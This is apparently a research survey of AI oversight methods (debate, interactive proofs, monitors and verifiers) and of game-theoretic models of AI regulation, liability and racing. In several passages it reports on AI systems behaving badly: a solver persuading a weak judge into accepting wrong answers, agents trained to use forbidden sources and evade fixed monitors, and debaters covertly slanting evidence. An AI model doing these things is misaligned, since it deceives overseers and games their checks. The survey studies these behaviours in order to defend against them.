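*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for commitment. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim to examine further.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so he finds a false subclaim about a quarter of the time. If she relies on only 50 of the 99, he objects. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 293 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it at least 99 per cent of the time. Examining every subclaim would take nearly a million judgments (99³).

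Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is best whatever the other debater does. The guarantee also applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average. But both protocols cover the same class of stable problems. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can consult but not analyse. To cover more problems, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

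### Proof without an opponent

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which has reason to tell the truth. An interactive proof needs only one prover, which can be untrusted and convinces a weak verifier by answering its questions. But the classic methods need a complete mathematical description of the calculation being checked, and nobody has one for human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every calculation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all.

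Chen and colleagues construct proofs for two special cases. In the first, the result stays the same if a small share of the answers is wrong. Suppose the result changes only if at least 2 per cent of the answers are wrong. If it has changed, checking 150 answers at random would find an error about 95 per cent of the time, even if there were millions of answers. In the second case, the black box follows a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that its values at some points constrain its values elsewhere, so the verifier needs to consult the black box only once. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert a person's judgment.

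A person questioning one model can also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a review that ends as soon as a check fails and accepts the claim after enough checks pass. For example, suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets ten requirements, but it fails one of them. A random check has a 10 per cent chance of finding the failure. If the reviewer also makes a mistake in 1 per cent of checks, the false claim can pass each check with probability up to 91 per cent. Reducing the chance of accepting it to 5 per cent takes 32 checks, but a true claim would pass all 32 only about 72 per cent of the time.

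Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one, but only if splitting the work makes each check easy enough. If each check had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, five would be enough to catch false claims reliably, and a true claim would pass about 95 per cent of the time. Their simulations used two language models and no people, so they do not show how reliable human reviewers would be.

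### Correct verdicts with slanted evidence

Even a debate that always reaches the right verdict may influence the judge in other ways. For example, an AI arguing truthfully that a bridge design is safe could choose facts that also favour one supplier. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using a mathematical model of doubly-efficient debate. One debater, Alice, reports a probability at each step, and her opponent, Bob, can successfully challenge it only if it is wrong by a large enough margin. Alice can therefore shift her reports slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question.

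The amount of information grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift. If she halves the shift, she conveys a quarter as much per round, but she can convey the same total over four times as many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose comparing her reports over several rounds to detect a persistent shift. This comparison gives the judge more work and limits only this way of slanting the evidence.

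### Debate before human judges

The theorems assume that the judge can reliably settle the final step. In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels. Later studies with written arguments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Studies in 2024 found a similar advantage with stronger language models, but no consistent gain when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

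*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. With consultancy, it was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

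This supports the idea that an opposing argument helps, but 57.6 per cent is still close to a coin toss. A developer who used these verdicts for training would reward the wrong side in more than four debates out of ten. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

A fair test should also compare the judge with someone who simply accepts the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each on law, medicine and an invented language. The participants knew the model was usually right, and its answers were correct 75 per cent of the time. They were right 55 per cent of the time before questioning the model and 71 per cent afterwards, which was still worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

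Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but showed no clear gain overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A judge may also be swayed by a debater's style of argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which changes in style moved verdicts toward the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

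### Debate before weaker models

Using a model as the judge saves human time, but the benefit of debate varies between models. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent when the researchers had not given it a prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although chance could explain that fall. Panels of several models did not significantly improve accuracy. When the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

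Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with hearing only from the proposer, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

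Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A critic must therefore be good at recognising errors, which can differ from being good at solving the problem. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique might be enough. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the puzzles had answers that a computer could check.

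### Training through debate

A judge that does well in a single test may fail once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were to accept it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

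Without a critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers. Keeping accuracy stable matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

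This result depended on limiting the critic's word count. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, even when the solver was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Zero-sum rewards do not ensure that the truthful side wins, because either side may learn to exploit the judge.

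The judge's mistakes can also affect later debates. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debaters that must learn what the judge considers correct. They construct problems that a learner can master after *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge errs in *k* rounds, any learner may make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, the number of mistakes eventually stays close to *k*.

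Lechner and colleagues also give examples in which opposing debaters cannot learn the answer, but cooperating debaters can learn it after a few mistakes because they can choose the arguments that reveal the most about the judge's standard. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a related method in which two models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check. Neither approach includes an opponent with a reason to expose errors, so overseers need some other reason to expect honest cooperation.

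### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

Many AI agents perform long tasks, and the overseer may see only the final result. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of an opposing critic to this case. In its game, an agent does a task, and a monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions. The monitor then either describes a deception, citing evidence, or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier checks the report.

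The verifier gives the monitor 1 point for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −1 for a false accusation or a missed deception. When the verifier confirms a deception, the agent receives a penalty. Unlike the auditor in the inspection game, this monitor loses no points for checking but does lose points for missing misconduct. It has no reason to stop checking when misconduct becomes rare, so the game can have an equilibrium with no deception.

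The equilibrium requires the monitor to give its best report after every possible record, including records an honest agent would never produce. The agent then chooses its best response. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds what the agent gains from deception, every such equilibrium is free of deception. If the verifier is imperfect, its average error on every possible report must also be below half a point. A correct report should score at least 1 point more than a wrong one, so errors this small cannot make the wrong report score higher. The penalty must also still exceed the gain from deception after allowing for these errors.

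To test the method, Li and colleagues started with small open models they had trained to do well on tasks by deceptive means. In SearchQA, the agent answered questions and could use a forbidden source that contained the answers. In WebShop, it made purchases and could use forbidden tools. In a role-playing task, it had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive. The table gives results for an agent with eight billion parameters.

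| Oversight during training | Deceptive role-play answers | SearchQA: used forbidden source | SearchQA: succeeded without it | WebShop: succeeded without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor giving verdicts | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor writing critiques | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
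| Smaller monitor trained with the agent | 5.6% | 0% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

When the monitor was fixed, the agent often found forms of deception that it missed, and training then reinforced them. A monitor that kept learning could respond as the agent changed. The smaller monitor, with only three billion parameters, took longer to catch up but eventually worked about as well.

However, the verifier in that test had eight billion parameters, the same as the agent, so the experiment did not show that an overseer entirely weaker than the agent can succeed. The verifier first checked that the evidence the monitor quoted appeared in the record, then reasoned about whether that evidence supported the accusation. When Li and colleagues removed either step, the trained agent used the forbidden source almost every time.

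In the full system, they estimated the verifier's error at about 0.18 points, well below the limit of 0.5. But that estimate comes from error rates averaged over many reports, while the theorem requires a small error on every possible report. An agent could still learn to produce the rare reports that the verifier gets wrong. The method also needs a complete and accurate record, so it offers no protection against an agent that can alter the evidence.

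## How do developers, users and regulators shape one another's choices?

The overseers described above mostly work inside one company or one training run. A company's spending on them also depends on customers who may refuse its products, regulators who may fine it, rivals who may release first, and firms that build on its models. Researchers have modelled these pressures in several ways, but AI regulation has so far had few observable effects to test their models against.

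### Three populations that copy what pays

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members copy successful strategies, so nobody has to work out an equilibrium. If developers who skip safety work earn more than those who do it, others imitate them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio et al., 2025) uses a game with three such populations. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers comply with safety rules or ignore them, and regulators enforce the rules or do nothing.

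In one version, adoption gives each party a payoff of 4, except that a user who adopts an unsafe system gets −0.4. The regulator benefits from adoption because its budget grows with the industry, for example through a tax on sales. Complying reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcing reduces the regulator's by 0.5. If an enforcing regulator catches an unsafe system that people use, the developer loses 1.5, while the regulator loses another 0.5 from imposing the penalty and receives a reward *R* from the government. The table lists payoffs for the user, developer and regulator, in that order.

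| Developer and regulator | Users adopt regardless | Users adopt only if the regulator enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, enforces | 4, 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Complies, does nothing | 4, 3.5, 4 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| Ignores rules, enforces | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + *R* | −0.4, 2.5, 3 + *R* |
| Ignores rules, does nothing | −0.4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If users adopt regardless and *R* is 0, the regulator gets a higher payoff from doing nothing, whatever developers do, so enforcement disappears and developers stop complying. Users then lose 0.4 each time they adopt, and eventually stop adopting. If unsafe systems were still slightly useful, users would keep adopting them.

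Raising *R* to 2 gives regulators a reason to enforce and produces an inspection game like the one between the solver and the auditor. In its mixed equilibrium, a third of regulators enforce and two-thirds of developers comply.

Now suppose users can see the regulator's record and adopt only if it enforces. A regulator that doesn't enforce loses all the income it gets from adoption, so it enforces even when *R* is 0. Developers then earn 3.5 by complying and 2.5 by ignoring the rules, so they comply, and users gain by adopting. In this equilibrium, the regulator enforces even though every developer complies.

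The result depends on the assumption that regulators gain when people adopt AI. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing if users stopped trusting it. Enforcement must also cost less than the regulator gains from adoption. In a version of the game where enforcement costs 5, a regulator that enforces the rules loses 1 even if everyone complies, so it chooses not to enforce them.

Even with a public record and cheap enforcement, developers, users and regulators can remain in a state where no one complies, adopts or enforces. If no users adopt AI systems, complying and enforcing only cost money, so neither developers nor regulators gain by starting. When every regulator enforces, developers gain from complying only if more than a third of users follow the record, because they are fined only for systems that people use.

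### Who tells users about the record?

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) report in *Media and responsible AI governance* that their earlier work also found that safe development requires users whose trust depends on how effective regulators are. That work did not explain how users would learn whether regulators are effective, so they add a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either regulators or developers.

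If commentators reliably expose unsafe developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing. Its payoff is then 0, compared with 3.5 for complying, even if the regulator does nothing. Balabanova and colleagues suggest that such reporting could act as "soft" regulation in places with no AI regulator.

Commentators also need a reason to investigate. Suppose a correct recommendation raises a commentator's reputation by 2 and a wrong one lowers it by 2. If guesses are wrong half the time, guessing gains nothing on average, so investigating is worthwhile if the effort it takes, measured on the same scale, is below 2. If guesses are wrong only 10 per cent of the time, guessing gains 1.6 on average, and investigating is worthwhile only if the effort is below 0.4.

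The model holds this error rate fixed. In practice, if almost every developer complied, a commentator could recommend every product and rarely be wrong. Commentators would therefore have less incentive to investigate as safety improved, just as the auditor did in the inspection game.

### Trust as checking less often

In these games, trusting a system means adopting it. *Trust or Check?* separates trust from adoption: a user adopts a system over many rounds, and trusting means checking less often whether the developer is providing a safe one. Some users always adopt and never check, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop using a system after finding it unsafe. One group checks every round at first, then only occasionally after a run of good results, while another checks occasionally at first, then every round after a run of bad results.

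Suppose adoption earns the developer 4 per round, safety costs it 1, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5. If users never check, a safe developer earns 3 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.5. If users check every round, an unsafe developer makes one sale and then loses them, so it averages 0.35 per round over ten rounds.

If some users check every round and the rest never check, safe development gives developers a higher payoff as long as at least 16 per cent of users check. But if a safe system is worth 4 per round to users and each check reduces that by 0.5, users who check every round get 3.5 per round while those who never check get 4. Users copy those with higher payoffs, so checking falls below 16 per cent and unsafe development again gives developers the higher payoff. Users who check the first three rounds and then one round in ten get about 3.8, so they have less reason to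 stop checking altogether.

*Trust or Check?* finds three long-run outcomes:

- Developers provide unsafe systems and users refuse them.
- Developers provide unsafe systems and users widely adopt them.
- Developers provide safe systems and users widely adopt them.

The safe outcome arises when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. In the example, an unsafe developer whose users fully trust it would earn 2.5 after a penalty of 1.5, less than the 3 it could earn by being safe. Low-cost checks still help because they limit what users lose by trying an unfamiliar system. If an unsafe system causes a loss of 2 per round, a user who checks and leaves after the first round reduces their average loss over ten rounds from 2 to 0.7 per round, including the cost of the checks.

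The same three outcomes appeared whether the simulated players copied successful neighbours or learned by trial and error. However, the model assumes that a check reveals whether the system is safe. If real checks can leave people more confident in wrong answers, as online research did in the study by Recchia and colleagues, making checks easier will help less than the model predicts. The model also assumes that every unsafe system in use is penalised, although a real regulator would miss some.

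### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi and colleagues also had language models play the three-player game, using three copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Each copy received one role and its payoffs, then chose an action without communicating with the others.

When users could not see the regulator's record, evolutionary theory usually predicted that they would adopt unsafe, unregulated systems. In the GPT-4o games, users tended to refuse instead, developers' choices varied, and regulators often enforced. Regulators enforced more often as the reward for catching violators rose. This is hard to explain by payoffs alone, since a regulator gets no reward if nobody adopts the system.

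With a public record, the GPT-4o players adopted, complied and enforced more often, as theory predicts. Trust stayed low among the Mistral Large players. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's choices may partly reflect its training data, which describe people who only partially trust AI and regulators who are introducing new rules. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the models may simply have reacted to words such as "regulator" in their instructions.

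The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how real regulators or users behave. It is more relevant to organisations that want to use language models to help draft or simulate policy, because two models with the same payoffs gave different answers. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may also play differently.

### When an unused model changes the rules

Developers can also influence a regulator by changing the options available to other people. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies markets in which two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. The regulator sets the market's rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, to make the outcome as fair as possible.

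In one example, the regulator's best rules give Alice a payoff of 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules, she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which neither side uses the new model and fairness is 0.990. This change raises Alice's payoff to 0.52 and lowers Bob's to 0.46, so Alice gains from releasing the model even though it goes unused.

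Shapira and colleagues looked for this effect in existing data on 13 language models playing bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. They compared more than 50,000 cases with and without an additional model. In some settings, neither side used the new model in about three in ten of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other. Allowing the regulator to ban one model increased this share. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, the share rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent, because a release could now change both the rules and the choice of which model to ban.

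The effect depends on a regulator that recalculates its best rules after every release and correctly predicts how people will respond. Real regulators know less and change rules more slowly. The data come from simulated games, and Shapira and colleagues do not claim that anyone has used this tactic in a real market. But they found that the old rules were no longer the best after 43 to 53 per cent of releases, which suggests that a regulator that never revises its rules would also do badly.

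### A weak rule in the supply chain

A company that sells AI software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts from another company's general-purpose model. Regulators have to decide which company should meet a safety standard. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses this choice as a game with a generalist, which builds the base model, and a specialist, which adapts it. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The generalist invests first, the specialist adds to its work, and they share the revenue.

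The full model covers both performance and safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simpler game about safety alone. Suppose the generalist brings the product to safety level *g* and the specialist raises it to *s*. The revenue equals *s*, and each firm receives half. The payoffs are:

generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²

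specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. If it adds an amount *x*, it gains *x*/2 in revenue and spends *x*², so without a rule it does best to add 0.25, whatever the generalist has done. The generalist expects this, so it knows that each unit it invests raises the final safety level by one unit, and it also does best to invest 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

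Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.45, below its current 0.5. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.45 itself. It complies because it still earns 0.0225, and it would earn nothing if it left the market. The generalist then earns 0.225, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and the product's safety falls to 0.45.

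| Minimum safety | Generalist invests | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 for specialist | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 for generalist, 0.45 for specialist | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1 for specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for generalist, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

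With these payoffs, a minimum safety level imposed only on the specialist backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall to the minimum. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer. The range is wider when the generalist has more bargaining power, starting at 0.45 if the generalist receives 20 per cent of the revenue and at about 0.3 if it receives 80 per cent.

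The table also shows that covering both firms is not enough if the requirements are too low. With minimums of 0.1 and 0.45, the generalist still cuts its investment and the product is less safe than with no rule. A minimum of 1 for the specialist alone doubles the product's safety, but the generalist leaves so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist earns nothing.

### Why firms might welcome a rule

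Minimums of 0.5 and 1 double the product's safety and raise both firms' earnings from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without the rule, the firms could not reach this result by promising each other to invest more, because neither could commit itself to doing so. Once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn about 0.31 by adding its usual 0.25 and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. If the specialist broke its promise, the generalist would be left with 0.125. Expecting this, the generalist would not invest the extra amount.

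Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule backfires whenever costs follow this squared pattern and the market already leads both firms to invest in both safety and performance, even if the firms can renegotiate their shares of the revenue. A rule on the generalist alone never backfires in their model. Rules that benefit both firms exist under similar conditions, but may not if investing in safety makes performance much cheaper, because the market then already encourages firms to invest in both. In their simulations, a narrow range of rules backfired, reducing safety only modestly, and a wider range benefited both firms.

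The backfiring effect arises because the generalist moves first and knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall. Laufer and colleagues think competition among generalists could weaken the effect, since one that neglected safety might lose customers. The model also treats a unit of safety as the same whoever provides it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer notes that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the base model, so a product could formally meet the minimum while keeping flaws that only the generalist could have fixed.

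No one has measured this effect in AI regulation, so Laufer and colleagues look for similar incentives elsewhere. In the 1990s, US courts held the internet provider Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe avoided liability because it did not. These rulings gave providers a reason to stop moderating, which is partly why Congress passed Section 230 to protect them from such liability. In the second example, online platforms spent record sums campaigning for California's Proposition 22, which gave their drivers modest minimum benefits while classifying them as independent contractors. Both cases show that a limited rule can have unwanted effects or serve the larger firm, but they concern speech and employment, so they do not show that a base-model developer would cut its safety budget.

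### Liability along a chain of agents

Regulators can also make firms pay for harm after it happens, but it is hard to decide who should pay when one failure causes another. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) examines chains in which one participant's failure can bring down the next. If only the participant that failed first is liable, those further along are better off when an earlier one fails, because they then pay nothing. The first participant in the chain may spend far more on prevention than is efficient, and there is no limit to how wasteful such a rule can be. A better rule divides liability so that each participant wants all the others to invest the efficient amount.

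*The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models liability for AI agents that pass work along a chain. Each handoff can lose context, add auditing work and make it harder to tell who caused a mistake. In the model, a regulator decides what share of these costs developers must bear, and the developers then decide how many handoffs to use.

Suppose the first handoff is worth 10 to the developers, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2. Each handoff costs 5 in total, so society does best with two. If developers bear 60 per cent of the cost, each handoff costs them 3, so they use three. If they bear 30 per cent, each costs them 1.5, so they use all four. Society loses 1 on the third handoff and 3 on the fourth.

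Hoshino proves that developers always use too many handoffs if they bear less than the full cost. Enforcing liability is expensive, however, so the best share for developers to bear balances fewer handoffs against more enforcement. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to about a quarter.

Over-delegation follows from the assumption that other people bear part of the loss when something goes wrong. A company that ran the whole chain and paid for every mistake would not have this reason to add handoffs. Delegating can also improve the work, because a fresh agent does not have to process everything that came before. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs this benefit against what is lost in a handoff. In its simplest case, the ideal number of steps per agent grows with the square root of the loss per handoff,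 so quadrupling the loss doubles the ideal number of steps. Both models are theoretical, and a regulator would need measurements of real handoff losses to choose a liability share.

### Racing to be first

A developer may also cut safety because a rival is close behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its system avoids disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at less, and a disaster at 0.

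Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and each values the other's safe success half as much as its own. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the follower could overtake it with a level just under 0.3. That would give the follower a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it let the leader win. To remove this temptation, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2, which means the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. The follower's payoff from overtaking is then at most 0.1, the same as it expects if the leader wins.

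The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the gap between how much the follower values its own success and how much it values the leader's safe success, up to a maximum of 1. If that gap is 0.5, a lead of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.5. If each team values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.9, the gap is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Reducing hostility between the teams can therefore improve safety as much as giving one of them a larger lead.

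Information about skill can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and each values the other's safe success at 0.5. If neither team knows either skill level, both choose a safety level of 0.3 in equilibrium. If both levels are public, the average lead is 0.1 and the winner's average safety level falls to 0.2, because teams that know they are close together cut safety sharply. This result applies to information about progress, and publishing safety measures could have a different effect, for example if it allowed teams to make binding agreements.

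These results assume a single race in which the winner takes everything. AI companies have so far shared the market and competed over many releases, which gives them less reason to take large risks to finish first. Buscemi and colleagues cite work on repeated AI races in which safe development becomes more common because each team can respond to the other's earlier choices. The single-race model is more relevant if developers expect one breakthrough to give its owner a lasting advantage. It also assumes that safety work delays release, so it would not apply to safety improvements that make a product easier to sell.

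### Loyal agents that fail together

Even if every developer builds an agent that does what its user wants, the agents may produce a bad result when they interact. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person delegates to one AI agent and only the agents act.

In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces its value by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose the passengers have the same preferences as their cars.

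| | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes beachfront road |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes beachfront road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beachfront road, the average would be 4. Neither car has disobeyed its passenger or made a mistake.

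The loss can be much larger. Suppose two companies' agents share a computing service. If both agents limit their requests, each company gets 99. If only one sends unlimited requests, its company gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both send unlimited requests, each company gets 1. Each agent does better by sending unlimited requests whatever the other does, so both do, and each company gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents can lose a share of the possible benefit arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

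Agents that cooperate perfectly may still favour one person. Suppose one option gives two people 10 and 1, while another gives them 6 each. The first person's agent multiplies its user's values by ten, which does not change how it ranks the options. If the agents maximise the sum of their own scores, they compare 100 + 1 with 60 + 6 and pick the first option, which gives the two people a total of 11 instead of 12. Sourbut and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on the loss to people using a formula that includes misalignment, individual mistakes, failures to cooperate and differences in how much weight the agents give each person.

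In tests of the formula on randomly generated games with known payoffs, people's average payoff rose as alignment, capability or cooperation improved. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because coordination is easy when there are few options. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited data, because estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but did not.

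The central result assumes that agents cannot make binding agreements. If the two cars could agree to take turns on the motorway, both passengers would average 4 over time. But the same ability could help agents collude, as when two companies' pricing agents agree to overcharge customers. The experiments show why testing each agent alone with its own user cannot rule out failures to cooperate, but they involved no AI systems, so they do not measure how often real agents would fail.

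## What stays constant when every player adapts?

When an overseer changes the rules, the other players change what they do. Harsher penalties led the auditor to check less, and a weak safety rule led one firm to stop investing in safety. An overseer therefore needs to know what remains true after everyone has adapted. Researchers have no agreed list of such invariants for AI oversight. General game theory supplies some candidates for what stays constant when the AI changes its strategy, when the players reach a different equilibrium, or when behaviour changes during learning.

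### Guarantees against any strategy

A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. In the earlier example, with 10 units of harm at stake in medicine and 5 in coding, a single reviewer can limit average harm to about 3.3 by covering medicine two-thirds of the time. The attacker can guarantee that much harm by striking medicine one-third of the time, so neither side can guarantee itself a better result.

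John von Neumann's minimax theorem proves that the two guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The reviewer therefore loses nothing by announcing the odds. But if the attacker learns in advance which field the reviewer has drawn, it can always attack the other, and average harm doubles to about 6.7.

The guarantee covers only the moves in the model. If the system could also do 8 units of harm in customer service, where nobody checks, the limit of 3.3 would no longer hold. A guaranteed payoff can also have little to do with safety. In the audit game between the solver and the auditor, the auditor's security level is 0, which it can guarantee by never auditing.

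An overseer who does not know the payoffs can still learn from experience. The standard measure of how well it learns is regret, the gap between what a learner earned on average and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same moves by its opponents. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) analyses a broad family of learning rules that adjust continuously. Under these rules, a learner's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/time, whatever its opponents do.

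Learning is slower when it happens in separate rounds. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that average regret then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and that no method does better against an opponent that knows the algorithm. Playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts average regret to a tenth. Over a million rounds, such a bound still allows total regret on the order of a thousand rounds' worth of harm, so it offers little protection against a rare disaster.

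### When every equilibrium has to be acceptable

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the overseer the same payoff. Suppose one gave it 5 and another gave it 3. In the first, the opponent is already doing as much damage as it can, so the overseer's strategy there earns at least 5 against any strategy the opponent could choose. In the second, the overseer could switch to that strategy and raise its payoff from 3 to at least 5, so the second was not an equilibrium.

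This argument fails with three players. In the game where two developers decide whether to publish test results, each gets 4 in one equilibrium and 2 in another. Adding a bystander who loses whatever the developers gain makes the game zero-sum, but the bystander loses 8 in the first equilibrium and 4 in the second.

When equilibria differ, a designer can try to choose rules under which all of them are acceptable, which economists call full implementation. Suppose two AI reviewers know whether a piece of code is safe, but the developer does not. The developer pays each reviewer 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is calling everything safe, because a reviewer who objected alone would earn nothing. The reviewers earn the same in both equilibria, so the rule gives them no reason to pick the honest one.

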